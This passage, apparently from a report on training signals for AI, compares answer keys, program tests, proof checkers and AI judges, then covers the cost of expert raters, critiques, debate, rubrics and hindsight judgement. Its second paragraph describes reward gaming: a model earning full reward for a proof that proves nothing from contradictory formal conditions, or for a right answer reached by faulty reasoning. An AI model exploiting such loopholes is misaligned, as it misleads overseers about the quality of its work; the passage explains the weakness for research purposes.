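| Answer key | Whether this answer matches | Whether the key is right and the question has only one answer |
| Tests for a program | Whether the program passes | Which situations the tests should cover |
| Proof checker | Whether each step is valid | Whether the formal statement means what people intended |
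| AI judge with written principles | How the principles apply to each response | Which principles to adopt, and which prevails in a conflict |

A proof checker will accept almost any claim about numbers that are both greater than five and less than three, because no such numbers exist. If someone translating a problem into formal language mistakenly includes contradictory conditions like these, the model can earn full reward for a proof that establishes nothing. With an answer key, a model can earn the reward despite faulty reasoning if its final answer is right, as Kenton and colleagues note.

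People who make the judgement at an earlier stage, by writing a test or principle, can take more time than a rater has, consult specialists and, like the freelancers on Stagecraft, work before seeing any answer. But their mistakes affect more cases. A rater who misreads an instruction gets some of the labels wrong, and other raters may outvote them, whereas a rule that treats legal but unhealthy products as forbidden affects every conversation about cigarettes until someone notices and corrects it.

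### Cost and reach

Careful human judgement is expensive. Hwang and colleagues paid their experts an average of $31 an hour, so each ranking of three reports cost roughly $25. Ten thousand rankings would cost about $250,000. Waiting for the experts would also delay training, and by the time their rankings arrived, the model might be making different mistakes.

Showing raters critiques is among the least time-consuming ways to improve their judgements. In Saunders and colleagues' experiments, raters took about 6.3 minutes per summary whether or not they saw eight critiques, but they found more flaws when they did. Critiques can help with any task where a person can confirm a fault once they see it. They help little when confirming the fault needs the same expertise as finding it, or when the fault is an omission.

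Debate takes more resources than a single good critique and hasn't reliably helped more. It also slowed learning in training. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two competing roles stable, and only half of each batch was used to train the model to solve problems. The extra resources are easier to justify when the judge is weak, since that is when further rounds of argument made a difference.

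Experts spend time writing a rubric, but very little on each response after that. General criteria, such as those for a polite refusal, can be reused across millions of conversations, while criteria for one medical question apply only to that question, which is why *HealthBench* needed so many. Automatic checks take even less effort to run, but they cover only work that someone can specify exactly.

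Judging a response in hindsight, after seeing its outcome, takes little effort if a model simulates the outcome, but it is slow if people have to wait for a real one. Hindsight is the only one of these methods that gives raters information about a response's consequences. An assistant that quotes sources can show a rater that a claim about a product is true, but it can't show that the buyer will regret the purchase.
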